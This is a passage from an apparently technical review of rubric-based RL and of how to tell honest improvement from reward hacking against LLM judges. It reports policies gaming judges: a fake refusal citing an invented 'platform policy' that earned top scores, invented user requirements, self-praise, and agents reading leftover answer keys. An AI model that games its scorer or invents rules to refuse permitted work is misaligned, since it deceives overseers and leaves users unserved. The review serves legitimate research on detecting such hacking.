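The difference in brackets is the margin. Format is 1 if the list follows a layout that a program can read, and 0 if it doesn't. Without this term, the share of lists with a valid layout fell from over 85% to 67% when the generator trained on the margin alone, and to 23% when it trained on a simpler reward for ranking the pair correctly.

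The margin comes from a standard model of preferences. Li and colleagues treat the criteria as a hidden explanation of why one answer is better than another. Under a given list, the probability that the better answer wins is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A margin of 0.80 gives the observed preference a probability of 69%, a margin of zero gives 50% and a margin of −0.80 gives 31%. The best list of criteria makes the observed preference as probable as possible without straying far from what the untrained model would write. In practice, Li and colleagues reward the margin itself, which rises and falls with this probability. The derivation takes the label as given, so a developer can use it to find criteria that explain a label but not to check whether the label is right.

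Rewarding the generator for the difference between two answers' scores prevents one simple form of cheating, which is writing easy criteria. A criterion that both answers meet adds the same amount to both scores, so the difference doesn't change. The generator gains by writing criteria that favour whichever answer counts as better.

### Who decides which answer is better

EvoLM can form its pairs in three ways. One of them, temporal contrast, pairs the policy's current answer with one it gave to the same question 20 to 100 steps earlier. The later answer counts as better, on the assumption that the policy improves during training.

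The inferred-question method has the policy read one of its own answers, guess what question that answer was responding to, and then answer the guessed question. The method labels the new answer as the worse of the two. If the policy read an answer about sudden chest pain and guessed "What are the signs of a heart attack?", its new answer would probably fit the original question less well, and the label would be right. If the guess was close to the original question, the two answers might be equally good, and the label would be arbitrary.

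In the rubric-conditioned method, the policy answers once with a list of criteria in its prompt and once without, and the method labels the answer written with the criteria as better. This labelling favours any criterion the policy can follow when it is in the prompt, including a mistaken one.

Li and colleagues describe a mixture of all three as the default, but their main results come from a run that used only temporal contrast, and so depend on the rule that later means better. The mixture produced a weaker policy, with an average benchmark score of 67.8% against 69.3% for temporal contrast alone.

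A short calculation shows what this rule rewards. If the judge applies the criteria correctly, the average margin of a list is

average margin = w₁(n₁ − o₁) + w₂(n₂ − o₂) + … + wₖ(nₖ − oₖ)

Here each w is a criterion's weight, n is the share of newer answers that meet the criterion, and o is the share of older answers that do. The generator gets the most reward by putting weight on whatever is becoming more common in the policy's answers, whether or not that makes the answers better.

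Suppose that, for some kind of question, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 65% between the older and newer answers, while the share ending with a summary rises from 20% to 60%. A criterion for correctness then earns an average margin of 0.05 per unit of weight, and one for a closing summary earns 0.40. The generator learns to write criteria that reward summaries, and the next policy phase makes summaries even more common. If accuracy instead fell from 65% to 60%, the criterion for correctness would earn −0.05, so training would discourage the generator from writing criteria that reward correct answers.

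This feedback reaches its limit once every answer ends with a summary, because n and o are then both 1 and the criterion no longer produces a margin. The generator then has to find another difference between newer and older answers.

The later of two answers is more likely to be the better one while the policy is improving quickly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues repeated EvoLM's schedule with the same policy model in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). The policy's average score on five benchmarks was 60.8 halfway through the run and 61.0 at the end. If accuracy on the training questions was equally flat, the order of two answers was almost useless for telling which was correct during the second half of the run. Open-ended answers may still have improved in ways that these benchmarks don't measure.

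One of Li and colleagues' experiments hints at such a shift away from correctness. Under an alternative prompt, the generator's lists grew from 4.9 to 11.4 criteria during training, while the share of criteria with words such as "correct" or "accurate" fell from 26.0% to 9.7%. Li and colleagues explain that specific checks, such as a required number, replaced general demands for correctness, but the share of criteria naming a specific value rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%. Each list still had about one correctness criterion, but it now shared the weight with ten others.

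### A wrong answer inside the criteria

Under the main prompt, the generator learned to write fewer, more detailed criteria. For example, one question gives the perimeter of a rectangle as 48 and asks for its largest possible area. The untrained model wrote five equally weighted criteria, including "Correctly calculates the maximum area", which leaves the calculation to the judge. After training, the generator wrote three. One required the answer to be 144 (weight 0.80), and the other two covered the formulas (0.15) and the explanation (0.05).

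The change makes the judge's task much easier. A 1.7-billion-parameter model may not be able to check a derivation, but it can check whether an answer contains the number 144. The change also makes the generator the source of the correct answer, even though it has no reference solution.

Consider what would happen if the policy drifted to a wrong answer. A rectangle with sides of 8 and 16 has a perimeter of 48 and an area of 128, so 128 is a plausible mistake. Suppose the earlier answer in a pair gives 144, the later one gives 128, and both meet the two smaller criteria. Temporal contrast labels the later answer as better, and the generator's possible lists earn the following:

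| Number the criteria demand | Score of later answer (128) | Score of earlier answer (144) | Margin | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.86 |
| None, and the judge can't tell which is right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 144 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.26 |

If one list of criteria in a group of eight requires the wrong answer, 128, and the other seven require the correct answer, 144, the wrong list has an advantage of 2.47 and each correct list has −0.35, as in the earlier example of a single accepted answer. Training then makes criteria that require 128 more likely, and those criteria reward the policy for answering 128.

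The judge makes no mistake in the first and last rows of the table. It credits the answer that contains the required number and rejects the other. A reference panel applying the same criteria would give the same scores, so Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate would be zero. A strong judge might detect that a criterion calling 128 "the correct maximum area" is false, but its task is to compare the answer with the criterion.

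This example is hypothetical, and Li and colleagues report no such case. A model that solves over 95% of the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark should rarely get this one wrong. The risk lies in harder questions, where the generator's answer is unreliable too.

On those questions, the drift could begin in the policy phase. Suppose 60% of the model's lists require the wrong number, 128, and 40% require the right one, 144. An answer of 128 then scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68 on average, while 144 scores 0.52. The policy moves toward 128, later answers contain it more often, and temporal contrast labels them as better. When most of the lists require the right number, the same arithmetic favours that number. The method therefore works somewhat like a majority vote among the model's own lists, which can raise accuracy on questions where the model is mostly right and lower it where the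 model is mostly wrong.

Across 100 test questions, the share of criteria that contain a specific value rose from 6.9% with the untrained model to 19.3% after training. Li and colleagues describe embedding the answer as a strategy that the generator discovered, but for questions with a short, checkable answer, their prompt tells the generator to write a criterion of the form "the answer is equivalent to XXX" and suggests a weight of 0.8. The criterion requiring 144 was already present at step 100. When Chen and colleagues repeated the schedule, the trained generator's criterion required only "the correct maximum-area value" without giving a number, so training with EvoLM doesn't always produce an embedded answer, even for this question.

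### The case for EvoLM

The evidence that EvoLM improves the policy comes from twelve benchmarks. Eleven cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, and have answers that a program can check. The twelfth, AlpacaEval, consists of open-ended requests. Li and colleagues compared EvoLM with criteria from an untrained generator, with a scalar reward model, which uses no written criteria, and with "sequential" training, in which they finished training the generator before training the policy.

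| Source of the training score | Average of twelve | Average without HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 69.3% | 67.7% | 42.2% |
| Sequential training (best version) | 68.3% | 67.2% | 35.1% |
| Criteria from untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 67.0% | 45.9% |
| Criteria from GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| Scalar reward model | 59.7% | 60.7% | 28.3% |

EvoLM has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where it scored 86.2% and the policy trained on GPT-4.1's criteria scored 58.7%. Without that benchmark, its lead over GPT-4.1's criteria shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.3. HumanEval+ scores also varied erratically between runs. The score was 72.3% with a frozen judge of 4 billion parameters, 72.9% with 8 billion, 85.1% with 14 billion and 76.6% with 32 billion.

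On AlpacaEval, policies trained with criteria from untrained generators did better than EvoLM's. This result matters because a program can already score most of the other tasks.

Li and colleagues see the scalar reward model's poor result as a sign of overoptimisation, and argue that a fixed standard cannot keep up with a changing policy. The scalar model trained the worst policy, even though it picked the best answer 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, a test of scorers, compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's criteria. But the untrained Qwen3-8B generator is also fixed, and the policy trained on its criteria finished only 1.8 points behind EvoLM, so something other than being fixed must explain most of the scalar model's deficit.

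The comparison of judges is also hard to interpret. A larger frozen judge did not reliably train a better policy:

| Parameters of the frozen judge | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's average score | 67.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 67.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the criteria matters more than the judge's ability, and suggest that larger judges tolerate vague criteria. The pattern could equally be noise, since the paper reports one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs. An earlier version, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, rewarded a correct ranking instead of the margin and reports 70.0% with the smallest judge. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, only 23% of the lists ended up with a valid layout,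 but the run still averaged 69.5%, slightly above the main result. If the average barely changes when three-quarters of the lists are malformed, it is a poor way to detect faulty criteria.

RewardBench 2 gives better evidence because it tests the criteria themselves, using labels that don't depend on EvoLM's pairs. On its mathematics questions, the small judge picked the best answer 38.1% of the time with the untrained model's criteria and 54.0% with the trained generator's. With Qwen3-8B as judge, the figure rose from 51.5% to 74.3%. If the generator had mostly been writing wrong answers into its criteria, these figures should have fallen.

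The criteria also remained useful with models other than the policy and judge that produced them. Li and colleagues froze the trained generator and used it to train two other models. Qwen3-4B reached 65.2%, against 64.4% with GPT-4.1's criteria, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 46.9%, against 45.7%. Judges from other model families gained less than Qwen3-8B, and Mistral-7B got slightly worse on RewardBench 2 (28.7% against 30.1%). These results make it unlikely that the generator only learned the quirks of one small judge. They are less informative about errors in the criteria, because a list that demands 128 would mislead any judge that followed it.

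For open-ended questions, the most direct test compared EvoLM's criteria with criteria written by experts. GPT-4.1 ranked pairs of answers using the expert criteria, and the small judge ranked the same pairs using EvoLM's criteria. The two rankings agreed on 58.4% of pairs from HealthBench and 59.3% from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. Agreement was lower with criteria written by GPT-4.1 (52.5% and 51.0%), but agreement below 60% is still weak support for training on the resulting score.

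Li and colleagues did not track the training score against a reference judge in any of their experiments, so their results cannot show whether the score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The closest check compares one shared model with separate models for the policy and the criteria writer. The separate models produced more accurate criteria (48.4% against 46.0% on RewardBench 2) but an equally good policy. Li and colleagues suspect that the shared model is mildly biased toward criteria that its own answers already meet.

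### Labels from the old criteria

In Chen and colleagues' repeat of EvoLM, the scores became less informative toward the end of training. They tested the model on the same 100 questions at five points. The share of questions on which all eight answers got the same score was 32%, 27%, 27% and 29% at the first four points, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. That rise was 15 questions in a single run, so its size is uncertain.

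The paper's own method, RACE, trains its criteria generator on groups of answers that differ but get almost the same scores. When the scores in a group are almost all the same, RACE checks whether the answers differ. If they are near copies, it drops the group. If they differ, it treats this as a failure of the criteria and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for training the generator. The run switches to training the generator when high, uniform scores persist, and switches back when the generator stops improving.

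RACE thus replaces temporal contrast with the verdict of the criteria it wants to improve. New criteria earn

reward = new margin / max(|old margin|, 0.05), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The new margin is positive if the new criteria rank the two answers in the same order as the old ones. Suppose the old criteria gave the answer of 128 a score of 0.90 and the answer of 144 a score of 0.86. New criteria that require 128 have a margin of 0.80, which divided by 0.05 is 16, so they earn the maximum of 1. New criteria that require 144 earn −1. A small and possibly accidental difference in the old scores therefore determines which answer the new criteria must favour. Most stored pairs are less extreme, and old margins were below 0.025 in about 5% of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined.

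The two labelling rules fail in different circumstances. Temporal contrast can correct an old mistake in the criteria if the policy's answers get better, but it also rewards any new habit. RACE's rule doesn't reward newness, so a short-lived habit has less influence, but it penalises the generator for reversing an earlier mistake, even when the policy has since found the right answer.

On eight benchmarks with checkable answers, RACE averaged 73.0% over three runs, compared with EvoLM's published 71.3%. The share of tied groups stayed between 22% and 29%, with no upward trend. In 95.5% of those groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues infer that the policy has outgrown its criteria, but undemanding criteria or a lenient judge would also produce such high scores. The paper doesn't report a reference judge's scores for these answers, which could help distinguish between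 the explanations.

### Checking the criteria before using them

Other methods don't use labelled pairs and check the criteria more directly. *EVORUBRIC* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, again has one model write both answers and criteria. The model is given its own eight current answers and proposes four lists of criteria that would distinguish between them. A frozen copy of the original model, the verifier, then rejects criteria that are false, impossible to check, redundant, trivial or irrelevant to the task. A separate frozen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the answers against the remaining criteria.

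The generator earns reward for criteria that pass the verifier, for criteria that separate the answers, and for agreement between its lists on which answers are best. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone does not protect against a shared mistake. For example, four lists that all wrongly require 128 agree perfectly. The policy's score also includes a fixed set of base criteria written before training, which new criteria can add to but not replace.

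Removing the verifier gave the clearest measurement so far of criteria going bad under a frozen judge. Three people with experience of medical criteria checked everything the generator had stored for 20 medical questions after each of four passes through the training data:

| Share of invalid criteria | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the verifier | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |
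| With the verifier | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

By the end of the run without the verifier, 30 of the 192 stored criteria had factual faults. This category includes criteria that reward an unconfirmed diagnosis or agreement with a patient's false belief. Other criteria demanded a particular style or extra length for no medical reason. Even a judge that applied these criteria perfectly would have rewarded the wrong things.

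The damage appeared on only one of two medical benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model with no role in training, scored the finished policies:

| Policy (Qwen3-8B) | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Trained without the verifier | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| Trained with the verifier | 45.1 | 53.8 |

A team that looked only at HealthBench would have seen a gain of nearly nine points and little reason to worry about the criteria. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which edited criteria preserve a fixed judge's behaviour on a benchmark but shift its preferences on other tasks.

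The verifier is also a frozen judge that a model trains against, because the generator earns reward for every criterion the verifier accepts. The verifier agreed with the human checkers only 78.5% of the time, so it makes errors that the generator could exploit. Exploitation could explain the rise in invalid criteria from 1.1% to 5.1%, but that is an increase from two criteria to eight, and bad criteria that stay in storage could also explain it.

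Guan and colleagues also had the three annotators compare two policies' answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which policy had written them. The annotators preferred Guan and colleagues' policy on 21 questions and a policy trained with criteria from an untrained generator on 14, with 15 ties. The preferred policy's answers were more concise and relevant but no more accurate (20 wins, 19 losses). The overall difference is small enough to be chance, though the comparison doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

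### An outside standard for the generator

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses reference criteria to guide the generator, the model that writes the criteria. The generator and the policy share a base model but have separate trainable weights, and both update at every step. The generator earns more reward when its list of criteria spreads the scores of the policy's answers more widely, is more varied, is closer to the reference criteria, and gives the policy more help in revising its answers, as measured by the reference criteria.

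The last two terms matter because spread doesn't depend on which answers score higher. If half the answers give 128 and half give 144, criteria that require either number spread the scores equally. Variety doesn't favour the right number either. To find out how much the reference criteria contribute, Ding and colleagues trained a version that instead used the generator's own criteria to measure whether a revision had improved an answer.

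| Training of Qwen3-4B | HealthBench (hard cases) | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Then fixed reference criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then trained generator, with reference criteria | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Then trained generator, without reference criteria | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

All the training used HealthBench questions. Removing the reference criteria lowered the score there by less than three points, but lowered it by about 19 points on RaR-Medicine, another medical benchmark, and on FollowBench, which tests whether a model obeys constraints. Ding and colleagues describe the version without reference criteria as a success because of its HealthBench score, although it did much worse than the untrained model on the other two benchmarks.

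But most of that decline came before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers had already lowered both scores by 9 to 10 points, and reinforcement learning with the generator that lacked reference criteria lowered them by only about 4 more. The policy trained on fixed reference criteria declined by similar amounts. The results suggest that a trained generator benefits greatly from an outside standard, but they don't show that training criteria with the policy is worse than fixing them. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's preferences.

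*DecoEvo* (2026) keeps every model's weights fixed and revises two sets of written instructions, one for answering questions and one for writing criteria. The paper warns that selecting new criteria by how well the current answers score can create apparent progress by making the criteria easier to satisfy. DecoEvo therefore does not use the answers' overall score to reward changes to the criteria. Separate audits check whether the criteria cover what the question requires and whether they distinguish between answers. EvoLM's margin also removes the incentive for easy criteria, but EvoLM has no coverage check.

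*DecoEvo* reports relative improvements of 2.8% to 5.0% in average score over a method called SkillOpt. Each benchmark's own criteria stayed hidden until the final evaluation, so the revisions could not exploit them directly. But during the revisions, the same frozen model answers the questions, writes the criteria, judges the answers and carries out the audits. If that model wrongly calculates the largest area as 128, it can write that number into the criteria and then approve it in the audit.

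## Telling honest improvement from exploitation

A rise in the training score can mix real gains with exploitation, so a definition of honest improvement has to split a gain into parts. Wang and colleagues' model of the score, as true quality plus bias plus noise, makes this possible. Over many answers the noise roughly cancels, and between two checkpoints

change in score = change in true quality + change in bias

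The first term is honest improvement and the second is spurious gain. True quality is how well the answer serves its purpose, including in ways the criteria don't mention, so the bias term includes gaps in the criteria as well as judge errors. If the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while true quality rises from 0.55 to 0.70, then 0.15 of the gain is honest and 0.05 is spurious.

Whether a run counts as hacking depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues look at a stretch of training in which bias rises and true quality does not. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the trained policy's true reward with that of a reference policy, as in the earlier correlation-based definition. In its traffic example, the reference policy is typical human driving. Self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps stop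 completely.

The two baselines give different results for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score peaked and then slipped but stayed well above its starting value. If the panel measured true quality, the stretch after the peak would count as hacking under the first baseline, but no part of the run would under the second. A developer can use the first baseline to help decide when to stop training, and the second to help decide whether the result is better than the model they already had.

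### Hard cases for the definition

An answer can improve and exploit the judge's bias at the same time. Suppose training with CHERRL's self-praise bonus raises an answer's clean score from 0.60 to 0.70 and adds a line of self-praise that earns another 0.50. The total rises from 0.60 to 1.20, but only a sixth of that gain is honest improvement. The definition covers this case, but it doesn't measure how much improvement was lost to the bias. CHERRL's model with the warm closing remarks finished slightly above its starting score on HealthBench but 4.2 points below clean training. That loss is visible only by comparison with the clean run, and a developer with a biased judge usually has no clean judge to compare it with.

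A policy can also improve only in the ways the judge is able to check. If the rest of its answers stay the same, the improvement is narrow but honest. If they get worse in other ways, whether the improvement is honest depends on how much each quality matters. Experts preferred the plans from Goel and colleagues' trained model for meeting the requirements (77.1%), soundness (72.5%) and likely outcomes (73.4%), but less than half the time for clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%). During training, the frozen judge's scores for cost and effort efficiency rose, while those from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge, fell. The experts' overall rating still rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, so by their own weighting the improvement was honest.

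The third case is an error that the training judge and the reference judge share. True quality doesn't depend on what any judge thinks, so a gain from a shared error is still spurious. The difficulty is in detecting it, because apart from noise

training score − reference score = training judge's bias − reference judge's bias

If both judges overrate an answer by 0.20, the difference is zero, and the reference score rises just as it would if the answer had improved.

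### A reference judge from another model family

The usual precaution is to choose reference judges from other companies, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different those mistakes are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli then converted the overlap in errors into a number of independent votes:

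effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 = 2.18, close to the earlier estimate of two votes. Three judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.7 votes, and adding more such judges could never raise the total above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the judges' errors overlapped just as much on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

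None of those items came from a policy trained against a judge. Training could make the overlap matter more, because a developer who stops a run when the reference score falls will catch errors that only the training judge makes but miss errors that both judges make.

Testing a judge on a small sample can also overstate its accuracy. Wahi tuned the judge of code repositories until it matched 80% of the 15 human ratings, but it matched only 51.9% of the full set, where most of the ratings came from a model.

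### A policy that misled its reference judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from researchers at Meta and Yale, shows how badly a reference judge can fail. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, all Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Each small judge then stayed fixed while three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on its scores for up to 1,200 steps.

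The gold judge also scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test questions. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
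| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | ends lower than with full reasoning |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | hacking more severe than with medium-length reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | stays low while the training score rises |

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe hacking. Larger judges delayed the hacking and let the gold score peak higher. A penalty for drifting from the original policy did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tested. With the smallest reasoning judge (1.7B parameters), the gold score eventually declined too. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set was again a poor guide, since the 14B non-reasoning judge agreed more closely than the 4B reasoning judge.

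Researchers who read the outputs of a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B found that it had stopped answering requests, even though the gold judge's scores suggested that the 4B and 8B reasoning judges had solved the problem. Those scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbids writing text. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. All 100 outputs that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

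The gold judge treated the invented policy as real. For the essay request, it reasoned that the refusal was correct and the answer contained nothing adversarial, and it gave the answer 9 out of 9. Its prompt already told it to look for answers crafted to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this trick, without success.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This second policy had learned to add invented requirements to the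 user's request and then satisfy them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

The small judges probably inherited the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so tricks that worked on them also worked on the gold judge. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Policies still exploited a judge that had never seen that reasoning, but the gold judge did not reward the result. GPT-4.1 is a less independent check than it seems, because OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers did not use Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. The policies based on Qwen models also scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

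When a model produces the reference score, a fall in that score while the training score rises is good evidence of exploitation. If both scores rise, that is much weaker evidence of honest improvement, unless someone also reads the answers.

This affects the most reassuring results in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Their strong training judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and they tested their policies on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 decided whether the answers met them. A fake refusal would probably fail there, since it contains none of the medical content that the criteria require. Still, their runs ended by about step 475, and the Llama policy needed several hundred steps more than that to perfect its trick, although steps in the two projects aren't equivalent.

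### Benchmarks with checkable answers

A program that compares an answer with a known result ignores any praise or invented policy around it. CHERRL offers a direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues tested the model trained with the self-praise bonus on VerInstruct in both ways:

| Model | IFBench (checked by program) | Arena-Hard (judged by a model) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
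| Clean training | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Training with self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 10.5 |

IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, showed that reward hacking had hurt the model's performance. But on Arena-Hard the hacked model scored slightly higher than the other two, possibly because that benchmark's judge also rewards self-praise.

Such benchmarks cover only questions with checkable answers, and a policy may stay good at mathematics while its medical advice gets worse. Most of the evidence for EvoLM has this limit. The model being tested must also have no access to the answers. In some of Wahi's early tests, agents with file access worked in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations, and they read the answer key.

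### Human comparison

People are less likely than another language model to share a judge's blind spots, but they are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues recruited 25 experts to compare plans from the trained model and the original model. They assigned three experts to each of 100 research goals and allowed 45 minutes per comparison. They could do this only once, after development had finished. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice.

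The experiment is good evidence that training against a frozen judge can produce honest improvement, but only for part of a run. After about step 120, the frozen judge's scores kept rising while Claude 4 Sonnet's began to diverge from them, and later plans contained more unnecessary detail. The researchers therefore gave the experts plans from step 100.

In the same study, the majority vote of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A panel like this may detect an average difference over many plans, but its verdict on any single plan is unreliable.

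Training can raise human approval without making a model's answers more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models before and after training on a reward meant to reflect human judgement. Approval from human evaluators rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators misjudged the trained models' answers more often, and on question answering they more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. Models trained on a reward without the same flaws misled people far less often and became more correct. A preference for a trained model's answers is therefore stronger evidence of improvement when the evaluators have the time and expertise to check them.

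### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test called the self-internalization gap, which needs no second judge. It compares what the policy writes when given the criteria with what it writes without them. If training has taught the policy to meet the criteria, the two should become more alike.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put a question's criteria in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each of these answers with the criteria in the prompt, and how probable it finds the same answer given only the question. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token:

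Δ = (1 / NK) × Σ [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, criteria)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, N is the number of questions (300), K is the number of answers per question (10), and the sum runs over all 3,000 answers. Δ cannot be positive on average, because the answers come from the policy that sees the criteria. −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with and without the criteria.

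Suppose the policy gives the tokens of an answer about chest pain a typical probability of 0.60 when it sees the criteria and 0.45 when it doesn't. The gap is ln(0.45) − ln(0.60) = −0.29. If training raises the second probability to 0.54, the gap narrows to −0.11, and the policy has become more likely to write that answer without seeing the criteria.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly whatever the reason. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judges, the gap then stopped narrowing or widened again while the training score kept rising.

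A developer can therefore stop at the checkpoint where the gap is narrowest. In the medical runs with the weak judge, that checkpoint also had the highest panel score for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters (steps 250 and 200). For the policy with 32 billion, the gap was narrowest at step 325, while the panel score peaked at step 400. The panel score at the narrowest gap was at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below at the checkpoint with the highest training score. The difference is small because the panel score fell only slightly after its peak.

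The gap could also narrow because the answers written with the criteria got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel score those answers throughout the two runs with the weak judge, and their scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Length doesn't explain the result either, since answers grew longer under the weak judge than under the strong one, yet the gap kept narrowing only under the strong one.

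The gap measures progress toward the criteria, so it can't reveal what they leave out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still narrowing near the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without criteria. A false criterion could cause a similar problem. If a criterion wrongly requires 128 as the area of the rectangle, a policy that sees it may write 128, and the gap narrows as the policy learns to give that answer without seeing the criterion. The researchers' prompt tells the policy to stay truthful when a criterion requires a falsehood, which helps only if the policy recognises the falsehood. If the rubric generator trains alongside the policy, a team would also have to measure the gap against a fixed set of criteria, because the generated criteria would change between checkpoints.

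### Finding the onset in training logs

The fake refusals were obvious to people who read the answers, even though the judges gave them top marks. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this kind of reading. The agent is a language model, Qwen3.5-plus in the best version, that can sample logged answers, run Python code and keep track of hypotheses. It sees each answer's training step, question, criteria and total score, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps, and then searches more closely around the step where the shortcut starts to spread.

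The table compares its estimates for the six hacked runs with the onsets given earlier and shows the range of each onset under different thresholds. The simpler monitor uses the same model but examines three answers at each of 16 steps and judges each step separately.

| Run | Calculated onset (range) | Agent | Simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, closing remarks | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
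| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the layout run, where the onset is vague. Four of its six estimates fall inside the ranges, and the other two miss by 5 and 6 steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also detected hacking in all six runs, but its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the model it used. Giving the simpler monitor the scores did not help, and it still missed three runs. A warm closing remark looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in most answers.

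All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on an honest run. Each run also had one planted flaw that left visible traces in the text, whereas the near misses in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs have no common phrase or layout to search for. The agent worked on complete logs after training ended, when the shortcut was already widespread and easier to recognise.

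An agent can identify when exploitation began and still misidentify the exploit. In the HealthBench self-praise run, a version of the agent based on another Qwen model came within one step of the calculated onset, but it named a formatting template as the exploit. A developer who acted on that report would have corrected how the judge scored formatting and left its bias toward self-praise in place.

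## Freezing the judge, retraining it, or changing its criteria

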